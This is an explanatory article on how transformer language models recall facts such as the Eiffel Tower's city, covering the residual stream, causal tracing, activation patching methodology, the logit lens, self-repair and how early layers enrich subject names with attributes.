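# How language models recall facts, and how the recall is traced inside the network

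## The Eiffel Tower prompt and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", such a model continues with "Paris", although the prompt does not name the city. Training on a very large body of text adjusted the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it produced correct continuations like this one without an engineer entering the answers in a lookup table. Researchers call this factual recall and want to know which internal steps lead from the five words of the prompt to "Paris".

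Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, use a nearly identical prompt and point out that the answer "Paris" does not by itself show how the network produced it. The network might hold a specific link between the tower and its city. Or it might favour "Paris" after any mention of "Eiffel", regardless of the words "is in", because the two words often occur together. Both networks would answer this prompt correctly, and they would give different answers only to a different kind of prompt, such as one about the tower's designer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network to distinguish such cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the field as the study of how a model computes its output through its weights and the intermediate values (activations) that they produce. Most of this work concerns transformers,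 the network design behind nearly all current language models.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research on recall. Common words are usually one token, while rarer names are split into several. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. Some models also split "Eiffel", but the principle is the same, so this section treats the prompt as five tokens at five positions: The, Eiffel, Tower, is, in.

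The network first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers taken from a table called the embedding matrix. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At this point the vector at "Tower" contains nothing about Paris in particular, since it would be the same if the word before it were "Sears" or "Water".

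Then come the layers, 48 of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each has a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Both compute an update for every position and add it to the vector already there:

x(layer) = x(layer − 1) + attention output + MLP output

In most models, the MLP layer works on the vector after attention has added its output. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP layer run in parallel on the same input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw the whole computation as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Tracing a recalled fact means searching this grid, which for a five-token prompt and 48 layers contains 240 vectors besides the five embeddings.

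Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for the running vector at each position. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes back to it by addition. What one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. So the final vector at any position is the embedding plus the output of every attention head and MLP layer that wrote to that position. This is what makes tracing practical, because a researcher can take a single term of the sum, remove or replace it, and see what changes. (The formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each component reads it. For a fixed input, most of that operation folds into the neighbouring weights.)

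Elhage and colleagues developed this picture by studying toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. This gap matters because MLP layers are central to factual recall.

The plain sum is no longer universal. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team in which each layer receives a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs, and the weights depend on those outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a version of this design. Other designs keep several residual streams in parallel, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. The classic experiments on recall all used models with the simple update rule above.

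### Attention heads and MLP layers

An attention head copies transformed information from earlier positions to a later one. Take a head at work on the last position, "in". It computes a short vector called a query from the residual stream there, and a key from the residual stream at each of the five positions. The match between the query and each key gives five scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a third vector, the value, at each position. It sums the five values in proportion to the weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at "in":

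head output at i = sum over positions j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × W · x(j)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights that combines the value step with the final transformation. Suppose a head at "in" puts an attention weight of 0.8 on "Tower" and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining positions. The head then writes mostly a transformed copy of the stream at "Tower" into the stream at "in". At that layer, the stream at "Tower" could hold little more than the identity of the word, or a great deal about the monument. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head uses separate weights to determine where it copies from (the query and key weights) and what it copies (W).

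An MLP layer has no such sum over positions. Its output at position i depends on the vector at position i and on nothing else:

MLP output at i = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x(i))

The first matrix, W₁, compares the vector with a set of patterns, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Each comparison is one neuron. The function σ sets weak and negative matches to zero or close to it, and W₂ then adds the output vector of each neuron that remains active. Newer models use variants of this design that also work on one position at a time. Llama 3 has gated MLP layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs.

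So only attention can move information between positions. Without it, the prediction at "in" would depend on the word "in" alone, and the model would have to give the same continuation for the Eiffel Tower as for the Kremlin. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which. Such a model can predict "Obama" after "Barack", but predicting "Paris" after "in" requires attention heads to carry information about the tower from the second and third positions to the fifth.

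The restriction to earlier positions also means that nothing computed at "Tower" can depend on the words after it. The vectors at the first three positions are therefore identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". If the network retrieves "Paris" at the position of "Tower" in the first prompt, it does so without using the words "is in", and it must retrieve "Paris" there in the second prompt too, even though that prompt calls for the designer.

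### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, the network predicts the next word directly from only the vector at "in". It multiplies this vector by another learned matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so if the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 5, "Paris" is about 148 times as probable.

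Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes it as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding, all at the last position. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given head directly raised the logit for "Paris" relative to "Rome". However, the decomposition leaves out the computation at earlier positions. An MLP layer at "Tower" makes no direct contribution to the logits, however much the answer depends on it, because its output reaches the last position, "in", only if a later head copies it there. To measure this indirect influence, researchers have to change an internal vector and observe the effect on the output, as in causal tracing.

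### Features, superposition and circuits

The numbers in the residual stream have no labels, and dividing the network into neurons, attention heads and layers is not enough to work out what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that these parts are poor units of explanation. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer.

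Researchers therefore work with features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, usually as directions in activation space. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares each direction to a slider that attention heads and MLP layers push up or down as a token passes through the network. One slider might stand for "is in France" and another for "is made of iron". Barez and colleagues add that a direction counts as a feature only if raising or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way, so a direction that merely correlates with France would not count.

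Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons or dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five if they may overlap, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that learn to do this. The overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction also produces weak activity along its neighbours. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Facts fit that description well, since a model processing a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom uses what it has stored about Pietro Mennea. Superposition would also explain why a neuron responds to unrelated things. However, it remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for every feature. In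 either case, there is little reason to expect a single "Eiffel Tower neuron".

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. For this prompt, a circuit might consist of a head that brings "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", MLP layers there that respond to the combination, another head that carries the result to "in", and the connections between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a behaviour over a whole dataset. Others map a single prompt, with features as the nodes. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) does this for the Eiffel Tower's location in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Either kind of circuit can be real but incomplete, because finding one pathway that affects the answer does not rule out others that do the same job.

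### Why facts became a test case

Researchers in this area split a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an attribute (Paris), which many papers call the object. In the prompt, "Tower" is the last subject token and the first position at which the whole name is available.

The format comes from knowledge bases, databases that store facts as triples of this kind. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, proposed treating a language model as a knowledge base. They turned triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into sentences with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and said that a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap. Their test set, LAMA, included 41 relations from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 facts for each. The best model was BERT-large, which, unlike the left-to-right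 models discussed here, reads the text on both sides of a gap. It contained relational knowledge comparable to that of a database built by a conventional extraction system with some access to the right answers. It did very poorly on some relations, particularly those in which one subject has several valid attributes. Scores also depended on how the sentence was phrased, so Petroni and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on what the models know.

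They were measuring how much a model knows. The same material also suits the study of how it recalls, first of all because each fact has one answer that a program can check. This is partly because experimenters choose the wording carefully. "The Eiffel Tower is in" could correctly continue with "France", so many studies prefer a wording such as "is located in the city of". Other facts, like the holder of an office, change with time, and *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) points out that earlier tracing studies assumed a single fixed attribute for each subject and relation. Those studies leave open how a model chooses between several stored candidates.

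There are also thousands of similar facts to test, so a result need not depend on one landmark. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. As is common in such studies, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the results describe successful recall.

When a prompt has no added context, the answer has to come from the model's weights. Beckmann gives the example of a biography of Michael Jordan. A short request for one contains none of the details, so the network cannot be assembling them from its input. But if a preceding paragraph places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the model answers "Rome", it has drawn on the context. Monea and colleagues call this grounding and distinguish it from recall.

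The standard account of what happens in between comes from Geva and colleagues and has three steps. First, MLP layers early in the network enrich the subject by adding many of the monument's attributes, including its city, to the residual stream at "Tower". Then information about the relation moves to the last position, so that the vector at "in" encodes that the answer should be a location. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Tower" and write it to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. This account is a hypothesis, and there are competing ones. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that several independent mechanisms each push towards the right answer and that their contributions add up. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous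 Process* (2026) finds that the layers needed for a given fact are often few, with gaps between them. The three-step account can be tested. It predicts that replacing the vector at "Tower" after enrichment with the one from a prompt about the Kremlin should shift the answer towards Moscow, while the same replacement in the last few layers, after the heads have copied the attribute, should change almost nothing.

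## Tracing a recall by corrupting and restoring activations

In activation patching, a researcher takes an internal vector from one run of the network, inserts it into another run, and measures how the output changes. Replacing the vector at "Tower" with one from a prompt about the Kremlin is an example. The best-known version for factual recall is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL in 2022. Causal tracing uses the same prompt for both runs and adds random noise to the subject's name in one of them, so it doesn't need a second landmark.

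### Three runs of the same prompt

In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" as usual, and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector at each of the five positions after every layer, along with the probability of "Paris".

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds a random number to every entry of the embeddings at "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower", which damages the name before any layer has processed it. Meng and colleagues scaled this noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The words "is in" stay intact, so the model can still predict that a place comes next. But it has lost much of the information about which landmark the sentence describes, and the probability of "Paris" falls.

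The restoration run starts from the same noisy embeddings. The researcher replaces the vector at one position and layer, such as "Tower" after layer 15, with its copy from the clean run, then lets later computation proceed normally. If the model's prediction of "Paris" recovers, that vector held enough information about the tower to bring back the answer, even though the name was still garbled everywhere else. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other vectors in the grid.

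Two differences summarise the outcome:

total effect = P(Paris, clean) − P(Paris, corrupted)

indirect effect of a vector = P(Paris, corrupted with that vector restored) − P(Paris, corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. The total effect is 0.50, and four of the restoration runs might give these results:

| Restored vector (invented example) | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect |
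|---|---|---|
| "Tower", layer 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "in", layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "Tower", last layer | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "in", last layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The two last-layer rows would follow the same pattern in any model of this type. After the last layer, no attention head remains to move information from "Tower" to "in", so restoring the clean vector at "Tower" doesn't change the prediction. The last vector at "in" determines the prediction by itself, so restoring it always recovers the whole total effect. The four indirect effects add up to 0.82, more than the total effect, because the same information passes through several vectors on its way to the output and is counted at each one. The indirect effects therefore can't be read as shares of the total.

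### The traces of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, completed correctly. In the clean runs, the right attribute had an average probability of 27.0%, which the noise reduced to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single vector had a strong effect in two regions of the grid, which Meng and colleagues call the late site and the early site. The late site is the last position in the upper layers, and its effect is unsurprising for the reason just given. The early site, the last subject token in the middle layers, was the new discovery. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 (counting from 0), so restoring one vector out of hundreds recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise.

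A residual-stream vector is a running sum, so this result alone does not identify which components supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers but was only 1.6 for attention. At the last position of the prompt, attention mattered more. The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, whereas the 8.7 comes from restoring a single vector. Meng and colleagues report in their appendix that restoring the output of just one MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect.

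A further experiment tested whether recall depends on the MLP layers at the early site. A clean vector at "Tower" in a low layer could help because it already contains the city, or because it contains a clean version of the name, which MLP layers further up then turn into the city. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector but froze all MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLP layers have already turned the name into the city by that depth. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such transition. This experiment is better evidence for the role of the MLP layers than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it also indicates the depth at which the conversion happens.

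Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, to test whether the last subject token stands out at the early site only because it is the last noisy one. The effects shrank somewhat, but the early site stayed at the last subject token. Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, but attention played a larger role in the first layers.

Some facts don't fit the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In both names, the first word is enough to identify the company. In another trace, no part of the name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL seemed to predict that a musician played the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. A correct answer of that kind may not involve recalling anything about the subject.

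### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed from these traces that each MLP layer in the middle of the network takes an input that encodes a subject and produces an output that recalls "memorized properties about that subject". Under this hypothesis, the outputs of these layers accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in high layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token. The hypothesis localizes a factual association to the MLP modules of specific middle layers, as they process the subject's last token.

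They added that the choice and order of individual layers within the middle range have no further special role, and conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. To test this, they changed the weights of a single layer with an editing method called ROME.

The hypothesis is about what the weights store, but causal tracing only manipulates activations during one run. If restoring the MLP outputs at "Tower" brings back "Paris", those outputs carry information that leads to "Paris", but concluding that the matrices of those same layers contain the fact requires a further argument. The hypothesis also explains little about how the words "is in" select the city from everything else the model has recalled about the tower, because no noise was added to those words.

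### Patching from another prompt

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can run the model on a second real sentence. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens* that is similar to the Kremlin test. They took the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it at the same layer into "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This is one prompt pair in a demonstration of a teaching tool, but the result matches what the three-step account predicts for a vector taken after enrichment.

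The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several second prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language, since the fact stays the same. A pair ending "in the city of" and "in the country of" could find the components that select the kind of attribute. No pair reveals a component that works the same way in both prompts, even if the model needs it. For example, comparing the Colosseum with the Louvre would miss a component that raises the scores of all city names equally.

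Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching. Causal tracing inserts a clean vector into a corrupted run, which tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer. The other direction inserts a corrupted vector into a clean run to test whether the clean vector was necessary, and a vector can pass either test while failing the other.

A researcher who only restores activations, or only corrupts them, can miss components that contribute to the recall. Suppose an MLP layer at "Tower" can retrieve the monument only when it receives both the word "Tower" and the word "Eiffel", which an attention head has copied there. Causal tracing would miss this head, because restoring its output alone has no effect while the embedding of "Tower" is still noisy. Corrupting the head in a clean run would reveal it, because the recall would fail. Now suppose two heads each bring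 "Paris" to the last position and either one is enough. Restoring either head recovers the answer, but corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still works.

A successful restoration also depends on computation in earlier layers. The clean vector at layer 15 carries the results of clean computation in every layer below it, so a peak at layer 15 means that enough information has gathered by that depth to restore the answer. The layers that gathered it may be well below. Researchers can narrow down which layers those are with path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another.

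Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a component is necessary for a recall. In an otherwise normal run, the researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Zeros have no special meaning inside the network, so they can push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. Ablation also removes everything the component contributes. If ablating an MLP layer lowers the probability of "Paris", the layer may have held the fact, or it may have helped the model process English sentences about places.

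### Reading vectors without changing them

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. Normally the network multiplies only the last layer's vector by the unembedding matrix. The researcher applies the same step, with the final normalization, at every layer and position:

lens logits = unembedding × normalize(x(layer))

This produces a ranked list of tokens for every cell of the grid. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, the list for the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third, although neither is the next word in the sentence.

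The lens is the quickest way to see a fact appear, and it needs only one run. But it shows what a vector resembles, which may differ from what the model uses. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", and the lens showed "Seattle" among the top ten tokens as early as layer 3. The early "Seattle" disappeared when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, away from the point of prediction. They attribute it to an association between the words "downtown" and "Seattle" rather than to early recall of the fact.

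The logit lens can also miss information that is present, because early and middle layers may not use the same directions for a word as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens, which applies a learned translation for each layer before the model's own final step, did so in those earlier layers. An uninterpretable prediction from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

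Direct logit attribution splits the final logit into its terms, by applying the unembedding to the output of one component at the last position:

direct contribution = (unembedding row for "Paris") · (component output ÷ normalization factor)

The arithmetic is exact for this run as long as the normalization factor stays fixed. But the method misses the MLP layers at "Tower", and it also gives a low score to any head at "in" that mainly supplies information to later layers.

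### Noise, metric and window

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that some methodological choices in causal tracing change the results considerably. They put together 145 pairs of factual prompts with subjects of equal token length, then traced MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, either corrupting the subject with noise or swapping it for the other subject in the pair. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, while swapping produced a barely noticeable one. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

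Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. Noised embeddings never appeared in the model's training, so they may stop its components from working normally. The evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept working and attended to "John" instead. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend swapping where possible and using noise only when no comparable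 subject has the right number of tokens.

The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the correct completion, which leaves little to restore. Meng and colleagues, however, report that their results held under different noise configurations.

The choice of metric also affects how a trace looks. Meng and colleagues measured changes in probability, but the model's components add up to logits, and probability is not proportional to these. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.2% to only about 1.5%. In an Eiffel Tower example from GPT-2 medium, Heimersheim and Nanda show a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 that appears as a sudden jump in probability. Someone looking only at the probability curve could conclude that a single layer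 was decisive when the process was gradual.

For recall, the metric even affects which token looks most important. Zhang and Nanda divided the total MLP effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the difference between the two answers' logits. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The middle tokens therefore had the larger effect in one of the four combinations, noise with logit difference. This weakens the claim that recall takes place specifically at the last subject token, at least for names of several tokens.

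Both papers recommend the logit difference, which responds to small contributions and is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. But a corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to partly restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

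The last choice is the window, the number of neighbouring layers restored together. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original study, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. No MLP layer had more than a weak effect when restored alone. Several layers may have to work together to produce the answer, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, the peak should be attributed to the whole window.

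### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the rest of a network does not carry on as before when one component is removed, as ablation assumes it will. They measured the importance of each layer at the last position on factual prompts, using both direct logit attribution and resample ablation, in a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave smaller values than direct logit attribution. They had expected larger ones, because ablation removes a layer's own contribution and can also disrupt the layers after it.

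This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also compensated. They often reduce the logit of the leading token, and they reduced it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network and had been suggested as the cause. There must be another cause, which McGrath and colleagues leave open.

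Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's logit minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers it by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, involves no backup component. The network divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head's output tends to shrink that vector, so the division leaves all the remaining contributions larger.

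A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing in the intact network. If other components compensate for 70% of the loss, a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" would appear to add 0.3. Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still detects many important components, but it can rank them wrongly. Restoring a clean vector is less affected by this problem, because a component can be sufficient to recover the answer even if others can compensate for its loss.

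Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output pointed partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions, −1 exact opposites). So some of what a lens shows after one layer may be gone after the next. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the finding does not count against the original traces, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the same single-layer readings to newer models.

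### Newer models and reworded prompts

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 generate text from left to right. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps, attending to the text on both sides of each position. In a left-to-right model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the subject's whole name. Every position in a diffusion model has that access, so there is no obvious architectural reason for recall to concentrate at the last subject token.

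All four models nevertheless had the same two sites, an early one at the last subject token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late one at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Even among facts that the paired models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was only 18 to 57% of LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% of Qwen2.5's.

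Park and Jo used noise, probabilities and windows of ten layers, so Zhang and Nanda's objections apply to their traces too. But they also checked the diffusion models by zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time. This necessity test ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream, which makes it less likely that the early site is a by-product of noisy embeddings. LLaDA is the stronger case because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the site.

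Benz and colleagues found evidence against a precise location when they traced reworded versions of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For prompts about the Space Needle, the layer varied between 14 and 18. These are case studies of a few prompts, and Benz and colleagues say that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the network, but they object to using the trace to choose a single layer.

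The prompts that traced to layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, GPT-2 XL computes identical vectors for those words in both clean runs, so anything it recalls at the name is the same and appears in the same layers. The four-layer difference must come from how later positions use that information or from the random noise, not from the model storing the fact in a different place for each wording. The layer with the highest indirect effect therefore depends on the whole prompt. A broader claim about the middle layers still holds, because all three results for the Eiffel Tower fall within layers 12 to 21, a ten-layer window like those Meng and colleagues used, centred on layer 16.

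## How early layers turn a name into a set of attributes

Causal tracing locates a recall at the last subject token, but it doesn't explain how the vector there changes from representing a word to holding the information that lets the model name a city. To make that change, the network has to combine the tokens of the name and then add what it learned in training about the thing they name.

### Why a name needs a lookup

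The tokens of a name often mean little on their own. "Jordan" is a country, a river and a common surname, and "Michael" is a common first name, so neither token alone identifies the basketball player Michael Jordan. "Eiffel" is a weaker example because the word is rare and a model could guess "Paris" from it alone. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, therefore studied people's names. "Adam Smith" shares one token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith", but the three men have little to do with each other.

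Adding up what each token suggests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the network gave every token a basketball score and added the scores within a name. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four tokens. If the two basketball players on the left each score above some threshold, at least one of the recombined names on the right must do so as well. To avoid this, the network needs a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but to neither alone. A single neuron can compute one: max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) equals 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. An attention head with fixed attention weights can't, since it only adds up transformed vectors. The function σ in the MLP layers supplies the missing step.

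Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the process of combining tokens into words and names. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

### Joining the tokens on the last one

The name has to come together at one position before an MLP layer can respond to it as a whole. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, the Google DeepMind team found that attention layers 0 and 1 do most of this work for athletes' names. Ablating either layer had a catastrophic effect on the recall of an athlete's sport, while replacing the outputs of all later attention layers with their averages did little harm. For names of two tokens, the team could even freeze the attention weights at fixed values, which turns the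 step into a sum:

vector after joining = f(first name) + g(last name) + constant

Here f and g are lookup tables with one entry per token. Their outputs point in different directions, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. The sum contains little about the athlete beyond what the separate tokens suggest, and its additive form cannot distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan, so the lookup of the athlete's attributes must happen later.

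Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how models join fragments of English words. They found a two-stage process in layer 1 of Llama2-7B. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, taking one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative position into the attention scores, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Pythia, Llama and Qwen use rotary encoding, while GPT-2 learns position vectors, so part of any delay in GPT-2's recall may come from joining word fragments.

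Early layers also draw on distant text. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector for a token in its full text with the vector for the same token after cutting all but the last few words. Even at layer 0, the cosine similarity between the two was often between 0.9 and 0.95. Distant text mattered most for punctuation and for words such as "and", which can usually be understood without their neighbours.

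### The attributes rate

To measure subject enrichment in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues needed a number for how much a vector contains about its subject. They collected Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, split them into tokens and removed common words and word fragments. This left a set of words that probably have something to do with the subject. Then they applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores:

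attributes rate = (number of top 50 tokens that belong to the subject's set) ÷ 50

In both models the rate rose through the layers and came close to 50%. It was much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the subject and at the last position of the prompt. For "Iron Man", the leading tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, the leading tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback".

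The embeddings account for only some of these words. The embedding of the best single token in each name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, and the mean of the name's embeddings had 4.1% and 11.5%, so the layers must have added the rest. To find out which kind of layer was responsible, Geva and colleagues set the output of either the MLP or the attention layers at the last subject token to zero, ten layers in a row, and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Cancelling the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88% on average, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

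The enrichment also affects the answer. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors, those layers extracted the right attribute up to 50% less often.

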